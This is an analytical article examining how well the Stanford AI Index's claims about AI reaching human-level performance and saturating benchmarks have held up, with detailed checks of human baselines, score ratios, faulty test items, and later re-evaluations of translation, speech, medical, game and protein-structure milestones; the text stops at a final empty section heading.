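# How the Stanford AI Index's claims about human-level performance and benchmark saturation held up

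## What the AI Index reported, and how its claims can be scored

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University. It collects figures on research, investment, jobs, education, law, public opinion and the performance of AI systems. Since the first edition in 2017, its performance chapters have compared AI systems with people on standard tests. Later editions also report that new tests become too easy for these systems soon after release.

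The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived it and recruited Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, to its steering committee. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Shoham said the Index was needed because people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI for lack of data. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao paid for the first edition. The Index later moved to what is now the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the steering committee is now mostly academics, with some members from companies, including Anthropic and Google.

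The AI Index has nine editions. The third came out in December 2019, and the fourth, which includes results from January 2021, is dated 2021, so no edition is dated 2020.

Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, named policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public as their readers. A year earlier, Stanford News' *A Stanford-led survey of trends in artificial intelligence finds advances* said the figures also help investors and government agencies decide where to put resources. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) comes with a separate summary for policymakers. These descriptions of the audience are the publisher's own, but they suggest why the headlines deserve checking, since a busy official is more likely to read the summary than the footnotes.

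### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), introduced in May 2018, gives each system one overall score across nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable English.

A score of 85 on such a test is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score that a particular group of people got on the benchmark, or that researchers estimate they would get. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) put the GLUE baseline at about 90% for non-experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2019), AI systems passed that baseline in June 2019, thirteen months after the benchmark's release. By then, GLUE's creators had published a harder successor, SuperGLUE.

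Saturation is the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Saturation differs from reaching the human baseline. A test can keep separating systems well above the baseline if the baseline is low, and scores can bunch together below it if many of the remaining items have wrong answers in the key. The two events often come close together, and the Index tends to report them together. For instance, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024) lists SuperGLUE, ImageNet (image classification) and SQuAD (reading comprehension) as saturated, and also counts image classification and English understanding among the areas where AI has passed people.

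The Index reports the gap between systems and people in two ways, one of which is a difference in percentage points. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gives this gap for abductive natural language inference (aNLI), a test of choosing the more plausible explanation for what happened. People scored 9 points higher than the best system in 2019 and 1 point higher in 2021.

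The other is a ratio, which the Index's summary chart uses. Its human-relative score is the best model's score divided by the human baseline, as a percentage:

human-relative score = (best model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100

In 2019 Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, or 99% of the human baseline of 89.8. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports 35.5% for AI and 97% for people, which puts AI at about 37% of the human score.

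The ratio puts very different tests on one chart, but its ceiling depends on the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2021) gives a human score of 94.9% on the version of ImageNet that allows a system five guesses per image, so even a perfect system could reach only about 105% of the human score. On SuperGLUE the ceiling is about 111%. A line that flattens just above 100% may therefore be near the highest value the test allows.

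The ratio is also easy to mistake for a raw score. The 2026 chapter puts performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, at "close to 100%" in 2025, but it also lists raw scores of roughly 76% to 77% for two leading models from that autumn. According to the full 2026 report, the "close to 100%" figure is a percentage of the human baseline, and no model had solved nearly every problem.

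### The headline claims, 2017 to 2026

The nine editions contain three kinds of claim. A parity claim is that AI has matched or passed people on a task or benchmark. A pace claim is about how fast scores rise or benchmarks saturate, and a gap claim is that AI is still below people. The table gives one headline for each edition, in the original words as far as possible. The 2017 entry comes from Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the institute's summary page for that edition, and the 2023 entry from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023).

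| Edition | Headline claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Stanford HAI | A list of areas with "significant progress towards matching or exceeding human performance" | Parity |
| 2018, Shoham and colleagues | Four additions to a timeline "where AI shows human and superhuman abilities" | Parity |
| 2019, Stanford HAI and Perrault and colleagues | Systems passed non-expert people on GLUE; progress on SuperGLUE was "remarkably rapid" | Parity, pace |
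| 2021, Stanford HAI | Advances in language AI "have started to outpace the benchmarks to test for them" | Pace |
| 2022, Stanford HAI | "AI has not mastered complex language tasks, yet" | Gap |
| 2023, Stanford HAI | "Performance saturation on traditional benchmarks" | Pace |
| 2024, Stanford HAI | "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all" | Parity, gap |
| 2025, Stanford HAI | "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever", while researchers keep proposing harder ones | Pace, gap |
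| 2026, Stanford HAI | "AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it"; systems have also passed the human level | Pace, parity |

By 2018 the Index's timeline of milestones had fifteen entries, from board games to the classification of skin cancer. The four new ones were a video game of capture the flag, the team game Dota 2, the grading of prostate cancer, and the translation of Chinese news into English. Several entries fall short of human parity on their own wording. The Dota 2 system had beaten amateurs but lost to professionals. Speech recognition had come "within close range" of people on one set of recorded telephone conversations, and the Atari system had reached human level in most but not all of its 49 games. A fair score has to be based on each entry as the Index printed it, rather than on the title of the list.

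The 2019 edition extended the timeline once more, and the 2021 technical chapter dropped it. After that, the headlines were mostly about the tests and whether they remained hard enough to measure AI progress.

The 2022 headline was true, but it rested on the aNLI comparison, where the human lead had already shrunk to a single point. The same paragraph reports that AI scored 1% to 5% above people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The 2025 edition reported much wider gaps. The best system scored 8.80% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, and AI solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

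### The caveats that the Index printed

The Index has always presented these comparisons with warnings. The 2017 report cautioned that it "may present an overly optimistic picture", because researchers tend to build measures for the areas where progress is good. It added that a system's performance may collapse when its task changes even slightly. Brynjolfsson repeated this second point to MIT Technology Review that autumn, in *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017).

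A year later, Shoham and colleagues introduced the milestone list by asking readers not to over-interpret it. They wrote that the tasks were highly specific and that successes at them "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". The 2019 edition repeated this almost word for word. It also closed its technical chapter with a question that bears on the 2017 worry: "How can tasks where we're making no progress be measured?" A benchmark on which every system scores zero gives no progress to chart, so an index built from charts will tend to leave it out.

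The 2019 chapter also included a warning from Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed GLUE and SuperGLUE. Bowman said researchers were solving hard test sets about as fast as they could think them up, yet had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". According to the chapter, this can happen because a model may exploit statistical patterns in the test data, or do very well on some subtasks and badly on others. Bowman saw clear weaknesses in current methods but no clear and fair way to quantify them.

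The 2019 and 2021 chapters both disclosed in footnotes that the human score on ImageNet came from one person.

By 2026 the caveats had grown into their own section. In it, Stanford HAI lists test questions that leak into training data, developers' scores that independent testers could not reproduce, and good test results that do not carry over into real use. The section also reports "invalid question rates" of up to 42%, the highest being for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But its chart labels these numbers as precision among 50 questions, meaning the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. The numbers are most likely counts of faulty questions among those 50, because some values, such as 9 and 31, are impossible as percentages of 50 items, and 42 out of 50 is 84%, the top precision the text reports for the method. If so, they do not show how much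 of GSM8K as a whole is faulty.

### A test for each kind of claim

A parity claim holds if the system still matches humans in a better comparison, and also when it does the same task with material from outside the test, such as skin images from another clinic or news from another year. A better comparison might include more people, or people with the relevant training, working under the same conditions as the machine. A claim can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If a system fell short of a proper human comparison in 2017 and a better system succeeded in 2023, the 2017 claim was still premature.

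A pace claim holds if later benchmarks saturated at the stated speed. The most useful measure is time to parity, the number of months between a benchmark's release and the first model score at or above its human baseline. For GLUE, it was thirteen months. Many of the Index's pace claims give no number, so one can check only their direction. For example, the 2021 headline says that advances are outpacing benchmarks, and the 2023 edition says that saturation is coming faster than before. The 2026 chapter is more definite but gives two speeds. Its highlights say that tests "intended to be challenging for years" saturate in months, while a later passage says that harder tests remain useful for "only a few years". The evidence could support one of these claims without the other.

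The Index mostly describes results that already exist, so it would be unfair to score its claims as forecasts. The 2019 edition contains a rare exception, a question put to users of the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a single model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020. Their median answer was a 90% likelihood.

Gap claims are the hardest to score because most were accurate when published. A gap claim understated progress if the gap closed sooner than the wording led readers to expect. A number alone implies little about the future, but words such as "still" and "remains" suggest that the gap will last, while the "yet" used in 2022 suggests that it will close. Nobody surveyed readers on what they expected, so this part of the scoring involves judgment.

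The charts in the first edition supported several readings, as press coverage and Stanford's announcement show. The article in MIT Technology Review presented the report as dampening the idea that machines were approaching human-type intelligence. BloombergQuint's column *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017) went further and concluded that researchers were not much closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades before. Stanford's announcement was more mixed. It suggested that AI had in some ways "already arrived" in games, but it also quoted Shoham's remark that computers lacked the common sense of "even a 5-year-old".

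A true description can also mislead about pace because of the reporting lag, the time between the newest result in an edition and the edition's publication. The 2024 edition covered 2023, when systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench. By the end of 2024, according to the 2025 edition, they solved 71.7%. Anyone who kept quoting the older figure until the 2025 edition appeared was using a number that was accurate for 2023 but out of date.

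The choice of tests also matters, because once systems master a benchmark, the Index uses harder ones to show where AI falls short. Each edition can therefore truthfully report that AI is far behind at something. The Index cited complex language tasks in 2022 and complex planning in 2023, then added competition-level mathematics in 2024, Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, and reading analog clocks and doing household chores in 2026. A reader who remembers only that AI "still" falls short will get much the same message every year, even though the tasks have changed a great deal.

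The Index presents saturation as a sign of rapid progress, but it can make AI seem to be slowing down to a reader who looks only at the size of yearly gains. The 2023 edition reported in consecutive sentences that yearly improvement on many benchmarks was "marginal" and that benchmarks were saturating faster. Both follow from scores near the ceiling. The best ImageNet system in the 2021 edition already scored 98.8% when allowed five guesses per image, which left only 1.2 percentage points for further improvement.

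## Checking the human score behind a comparison

The human-relative score is R = 100 × M ÷ H, where M is the best model's score and H is the human baseline. Most readers look only at M, but an error in H also distorts R. A baseline that is 10% too low makes R about 11% too high.

The 2026 edition includes the scores needed to calculate R for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top score in 2025 was 93% and the human baseline was 81.2%, so R is 114.5%. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images, the best model scored 88.2% and the best human expert 88.6%, so R is 99.5%. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists multimodal reasoning among the areas where models "meet or exceed human baselines", although the chapter's MMMU figures put the best model 0.4 percentage points below the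 best human expert.

### What the ratio hides

Near the top of a test, even a large improvement raises the ratio R by only a few points. Suppose people and a system both score 95% on an image test, so R is 100%. If a new system gets 2.5% of the images wrong instead of 5%, it makes half as many mistakes, but R rises only to 102.6%.

Comparing errors instead of scores can reverse the ranking of two benchmarks. The best ImageNet system in the 2021 edition scored 98.8% against a human 94.9%, which gives an R of 104.1%, well below the 114.5% for GPQA Diamond. Yet people made about four times as many errors as the system on ImageNet, and only 2.7 times as many on GPQA Diamond. But error counts can mislead at very high scores, where many of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the answer key.

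The score a model can get by guessing also complicates comparisons with humans. GPQA questions have four answer options, so random guessing scores about 25%, which is already 31% of the human baseline. On a test with open-ended answers, guessing scores close to zero.

The formula also compares the best of many models with a human figure that is sometimes an average and sometimes a maximum.

### Who the humans were

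The 2019 edition's footnote about ImageNet correctly says that one person represents all humans, but it omits a second person who was also tested. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes two annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with five guesses per image and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong. The Index's 94.9% baseline is the first annotator's accuracy. GoogLeNet, the winning system in 2014, got just under 7% wrong, so it was less accurate than the first annotator but more accurate than the second.

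The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* dates the first system to pass human performance to 2015. That system, from Microsoft, had an error rate of 4.94%, 0.16 percentage points lower than the better annotator's. The human figure is based on 1,500 images, so its standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.6 points, and the 2015 result was in effect a tie. The 98.8% accuracy in the 2021 edition beats the better annotator by far more than that.

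SuperGLUE's human baseline comes from workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, who relabeled a sample of each test set. It therefore reflects quick work by non-specialists on part of the test. The AI Index gives this baseline as both 89.8 and 89.9 on the same page. The 2026 edition also gives two human scores for reading analog clocks, 90.1% in the text and 90.7% in the chart. A difference of 0.6 points matters little when the gap between human and model scores is 40 points, as it is for clocks, but it is larger than the whole gap on MMMU.

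For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2024) recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each of 30 subjects, and let them use textbooks but not the internet. They reported scores of 76.2% for the weakest students, 82.6% for the middle group and 88.6% for the best. The Index uses the highest score. None of the 14 models in its MMMU chart reaches it, but nine score above 82.6%. The 100% line on the summary chart therefore represents a paid crowdworker on one benchmark and a top student in the subject on another.

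The Index's human score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond is high partly because of how the questions were chosen. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, had experts with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answer questions that other experts had written. These validators scored about 65% on the full collection and 81.2% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen largely because the validators answered them correctly while most skilled people from other fields did not.

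Choosing questions by the experts' answers, and then scoring those same answers, inflates the baseline. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of two experts has a 70% chance of getting any question right, independently of the other, and the researchers keep only the questions that both got right. The two experts score 100% on those questions, but a new pair of equally good experts would still score 70% on average. The real selection rule also let in some questions that one expert had missed, so the inflation is smaller.

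A fresh group of experts gives a rough idea of how much selection raised the human score. For *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, 11.5 points below the original validators. Selection may not explain the whole difference. The recruits may have had less time or less incentive than the original validators, and OpenAI published few details about them.

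The table shows how much the choice matters, using the model scores given above.

| Benchmark | Baseline the Index uses | Another human score | R with the Index's baseline | R with the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 94.9% (first annotator) | 88.0% (second annotator) | 104.1% | 112.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% (original validators) | 69.7% (OpenAI's recruits) | 114.5% | 133.4% |
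| MMMU | 88.6% (best experts) | 82.6% (middle group) | 99.5% | 106.8% |

In each of these cases, the Index used the higher human score, which makes its parity claims more cautious. On MMMU, whether AI has passed people depends on which score is used.

On GPQA Diamond, the choice of human baseline changes only the date of parity. Models reached parity with OpenAI's recruits in September 2024, when o1 scored about 77%, and with the original validators that December, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. The delay is roughly the difference between the two baselines divided by the speed at which scores are rising. Here, that is 11.5 points at three to four points a month, or about three months. A badly chosen baseline therefore shifts the date very little when scores are rising fast, but could shift it by years when they are rising slowly.

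Some human scores are low because of the test conditions. Stanford HAI cites LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, on which the best model scored 57.7% and experts, who had only 15 minutes per question, scored 53.7%. That is an R of 107%, close to o3's when it first passed the GPQA validators. Beating experts who were in a hurry may be the relevant comparison for an employer paying by the hour, but it is a weak basis for a claim about comprehension.

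### A baseline with no source: SWE-bench Verified

The 2026 edition's most widely repeated number, "close to 100%" for SWE-bench Verified, is also the hardest to check. Stanford HAI gives it as a percentage of the human baseline, up from about 60% in 2024. The best raw score in the chapter's chart of problems solved is 76.8%, so that baseline would have to be around 77% to 81%.

The chapter gives no human baseline for SWE-bench Verified, and neither does the appendix, which has a note on where the model scores come from and a list of references. "Verified" means that people checked that the tasks were suitable, not that they took the test. One could argue for a baseline of 100%, since each task comes from a real software issue that a developer eventually fixed. By that measure, AI was at about 77% of the human level.

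The earlier figure raises a further problem. For any fixed baseline, H cancels out when one compares two years:

R₂₀₂₅ ÷ R₂₀₂₄ = M₂₀₂₅ ÷ M₂₀₂₄

A rise from 60% to nearly 100% of the human score therefore means that the best raw score grew by about two thirds. If the best raw score was 76.8% in 2025, it must have been about 46% in 2024. But the 2025 edition had already reported 71.7% for the end of 2024, and going from 71.7% to 76.8% is an increase of only 7%. For a raw score of 71.7% to equal 60% of the human score, the human score would also have to be 119.5%, which is above the maximum possible score.

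Differences in testing may explain part of this. The 2026 chart includes only models run with the same simple agent software, while developers often report results from their own, more elaborate set-ups. The summary chart may also mix raw and human-relative scores. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies without the underlying baseline.

The Stanford HAI web summary gives the rise "from 60% to near 100%" in a sentence that does not mention the human baseline. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that performance on the benchmark had jumped to nearly 100 percent, and Stark Insider's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index* (2026) said that "coding scores" had made the same jump. A reader of either article would conclude that AI could solve almost every problem in the set. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over*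 (2026) included the words "of the human baseline", so anyone who went to the chapter could have found the correct reading. The summary is still mainly at fault, because it is the part that journalists are most likely to use.

The benchmark itself was in doubt by then. In February 2026, less than two months before the edition came out, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark, which it had released in August 2024. It cited flawed tests and the leakage of test material into training data. Leakage raises the model's score but not the human one, and flawed tests can reject correct solutions from models or humans. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", with published checks for leakage and for hidden requirements in the tests. It would be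 sensible to check the human baseline too.

### The claim of error rates "up to 42%"

The 2026 edition also says that 42% of GSM8K questions are faulty. Wrong answer keys would affect both the human and model scores in the ratio, but the 42% is probably a misread count of faulty questions among 50 suspicious ones in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

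Truong and colleagues wanted a cheap way to find faulty questions. For each of nine benchmarks they collected the right and wrong answers of between 40 and 91 language models. They then assumed that a benchmark measures a single ability and that the total score captures it. Under that assumption, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

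P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It follows that a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with the question.

The researchers ranked the questions by how badly they broke this pattern and gave the 50 most suspicious ones in each benchmark to human reviewers. Because the method picks questions that look bad, the share of them that turn out to be invalid can't be used to estimate the share in the whole benchmark.

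The paper also supports reading the 42 as a count. Truong and colleagues print the number of invalid questions beside each bar of their chart and note that one question equals 2%. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, the team's summary, also describes these numbers as counts.

How much of GSM8K is really faulty depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues give several figures:

- Their introduction puts the invalid share at approximately 5%.
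- Their experiment uses earlier annotations that mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or 8.8%. The new review found another 16, which brings the total to 104, or 10.4%.
- In a separate check of the first 100 questions, about 30 were invalid. But some 28 of these were grading problems, such as software that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong key.

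Stanford University's (2025) account of the research put the invalid share at up to 5%. So Stanford published figures of 5% and 42% for the same work within about five months.

The correction does not remove the underlying concern. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second place on GSM8K after the faulty questions were fixed. A few percent of bad questions can reorder the top of a leaderboard, where models are only a few points apart. They could also decide a near-tie between a model and a human baseline, particularly if the people answered a small sample with a higher or lower share of bad questions than the full test.

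### The research critique and the reply to it

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two of the tests behind the Index's claims about language. They found that people and systems had often answered different sets of items, that some reference answers were wrong, and that the benchmarks' creators had disclosed little about who the human annotators were and how they were paid. They concluded that the claims of superhuman performance lacked a sound basis.

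In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that many were too weak or too poorly documented to support a meaningful comparison. Their recommendations draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to consider whom they sample and what they ask people to do.

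Several of these problems lower the human score. Poorly paid workers have a reason to hurry, a short time limit prevents careful reading, and people with little practice misunderstand the task. The second ImageNet annotator had a fifth of the first one's practice and made more than twice as many errors. Other choices raise the score, such as using the best expert's result or selecting questions that experts got right. A critic therefore cannot assume that every human baseline makes AI look better than it is.

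It is hard to test people and models under the same conditions. The experts who took MMMU could consult textbooks, while a model relies on what it retained from training. Developers can also try several wordings of a prompt, whereas people normally see one version of the instructions. Stanford HAI notes that changing the wording alone moved scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by around 4% to 5%.

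A rough human baseline can still be useful for part of what the Index does, because it is a fixed reference point. The baseline, H, cancels out when scores from different years are compared, so an error in it doesn't change the proportional growth of a line on the summary chart. The error only shifts the point where the line crosses 100%. That may be good enough for a reader who wants to know how quickly scores are rising, provided the Index keeps the same baseline and the same kind of model score throughout.

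A parity claim is also more secure when the margin is large. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points for the human score, 1.8 for the model's, and 3.3 for the difference between them. The model leads by 11.8 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The better-known objection to the human baseline, that selection inflated it, implies an even wider gap. So the claim that AI passed these experts on this test is solid. On MMMU, the standard error of the human score alone is about 1.1 points if it is treated as a single set of answers to the 900 validation questions. A gap of 0.4 points in either direction supports only the claim that the best model and the best experts were about level.

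Even a large lead can be misleading if a fault affects only one side of the comparison. If test questions leaked into the training data, a 12-point lead could be partly memorization, and recruiting more human experts would not reveal it. A modest lead can depend on one feature of the human test, such as the time allowed. On LongBench v2, the experts would have matched the best model if extra time had helped them answer one more question in every 25.

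## Testing the claims that AI had reached human level

Later tests exist for six entries on the Index's milestone lists: Chinese–English translation, speech recognition, skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy, the video game Dota 2 and protein structure. Below, a claim counts as overstated if a better comparison on the same material overturned it, and as holding only on the test if the result was sound but did not carry over to other material.

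### Translation

In its 2019 list, the AI Index credits a Microsoft system with "human-level quality and accuracy" in translating news stories from Chinese to English. The entry does not define human level. The paper behind it, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), by Hany Hassan and colleagues, defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for the system's translations and for human ones. This is a weak standard because a test can easily miss a real difference if the raters are inconsistent or inattentive.

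Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences in random order. The company released its data, and within months two groups of researchers had retested the claim.

For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators and showed them a human translation and the system's translation of the same text. One group of translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. The two research groups later published the exact percentages in a joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020).

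| What the translators judged | Preferred the system | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences (208 ratings) | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles (200 ratings) | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The system's lead on single sentences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.244), while the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The two comparisons had almost the same number of ratings, so extra data does not explain the change.

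This is probably because the system translated each sentence separately. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of these sentences cannot know that the others give the app a different name.

The result for meaning is not very strong on its own. Two translators rated each article, so the 200 ratings are not fully independent, and agreement between raters was low. But a second group, who saw only the English texts and judged how well they read, preferred the human version for both sentences and articles.

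Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a problem with the test material. Half of the 2,001 test sentences came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for the test, so the system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The sentences first written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, with a ratio of distinct words to total words 13% higher than in the translated sentences.

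Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers then ranked translations of 49 articles, and could see the neighboring source sentences as they did so. They ranked the human translations significantly higher for articles first written in Chinese. The system scored slightly better for articles first written in English, but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings. For sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated significantly better than the machine translations (p < 0.05). This result damages the parity claim most because it does not depend on new raters or on evaluating whole articles.

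The choice of raters also mattered. On the study's ranking scale, the gap between human and system was 1.05 points for the professional translators and 0.38 for the researchers, and only the professionals' gap was significant. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were just two professionals, but the difference fits the concern that non-experts overlook subtle errors.

The Index's claim was therefore overstated. Its December 2019 edition repeated the entry without mentioning either re-evaluation, though both had appeared sixteen months earlier. The organizers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest supplied the test set, were more careful. When an English–Czech system significantly outscored the human translation in their 2018 contest, they warned readers not to take this as evidence of parity.

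Machine translation has since improved a great deal. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiled WMT rankings for which annotators had marked errors in both human and machine translations. The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. It came 12th out of 16 for Chinese–English in 2023, but annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments, so the low rank may be due as much to a poor human translation as to good systems.

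The 2025 contest had most of the safeguards that the 2018 evaluation lacked. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), it used professional annotators and texts first written in the source language, kept in their full document context. The human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, which did not include Chinese–English. Results varied widely across the pairs, and from English into Icelandic the human translation beat the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points.

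Leading systems also still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which presents 3,456 hard items, gives the example of an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-meter world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Contributors could submit an item only if at least eight of ten automatic translations of it failed, so the collection shows weaknesses but not how common they are. Systems now match or beat commissioned professional translations in many language pairs, but that does not make the 2018 claim correct.

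### Speech

The speech entry is more cautious, saying only that Microsoft and IBM came close to human parity in 2017 on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

Microsoft and IBM disagreed about how many words human transcribers get wrong. Microsoft announced parity in October 2016, when its system's word error rate of 5.9% equaled that of the professional transcribers it tested. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM had transcribers work more carefully, and the best of them got 5.1% of words wrong. IBM's system got 5.5% wrong, and Microsoft's error rate fell to 5.1% in August 2017. The two human estimates differed by 0.8 percentage points, twice the gap between IBM's system and its best transcriber, so the date of parity depended on which estimate one used.

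The gap was much larger on CallHome, a set of calls mostly between relatives and friends, who speak more casually. IBM's system got 10.3% of the words wrong on those calls, while the company's best human transcriber got 6.8% wrong.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems from five companies, including Microsoft and IBM, on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, so a score near 5% on Switchboard was a poor guide to performance on other speech. The study is not a direct test of parity, because it did not use the 2017 research systems or measure a human error rate.

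The 2017 claim held only on the test, as its wording implied, and transcription still caused problems in 2025. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues transcribed short YouTube clips with Whisper, an OpenAI model. The transcripts were the hardest texts to translate, probably because of transcription errors, and the people who translated the Czech clips had to correct the transcripts first.

### Medicine

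The skin cancer entry describes a system trained on 129,450 images that classified skin cancer about as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists. The system and the dermatologists both judged photographs of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, collected 656 biopsy-confirmed images that included many patients with dark skin and used them to test three algorithms, one of which followed the 2017 system. All three did much worse than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists who judged the images by eye also did worse on dark skin, and the set included uncommon diseases, so some of the drop reflects harder cases. Further training on the new images closed the gap between skin tones, which suggests that the gap came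 from a lack of suitable training data rather than a basic limit of the method. The system that the Index listed did not have that data, and the claim about it held only on its original test.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the eye. According to the 2019 entry, an algorithm was significantly more accurate than specialists, missing fewer cases but raising slightly more false alarms. The underlying study used images from Thailand's national screening program.

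The first trials in working clinics went less smoothly. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of Google's system in Thai clinics, where nurses often took the photographs in poor light. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. An accuracy figure based only on gradable images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected, some of whom had to travel to see a specialist.

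A larger clinical study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The algorithm detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and both had false alarm rates of about 4.5%. The claim therefore held, at least for photographs good enough to grade and in the country that supplied the original test images.

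### Games and protein structure

The Dota 2 entry was out of date when the 2019 edition came out. It still called OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, "not yet superhuman" because it had lost to professionals in 2018. In April 2019, eight months before publication, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won more than 99% of over 7,000 games against members of the public.

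Both the match and the public games allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the result does not cover the full game. Still, the original claim, a win over amateurs under restricted rules, held easily. The Index understated progress here because it reprinted a 2018 entry without updating it.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is an odd entry in a list of human-level milestones because the entry includes no human score. It describes the system's accuracy as unparalleled, based on its 2018 win in CASP, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

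The next contest, in 2020, confirmed this. A redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. DeepMind and its partners later released more than 200 million predicted structures, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The 2018 system was far less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but the Index had claimed only that it was the best so far, which was correct.

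### Which comparisons lasted

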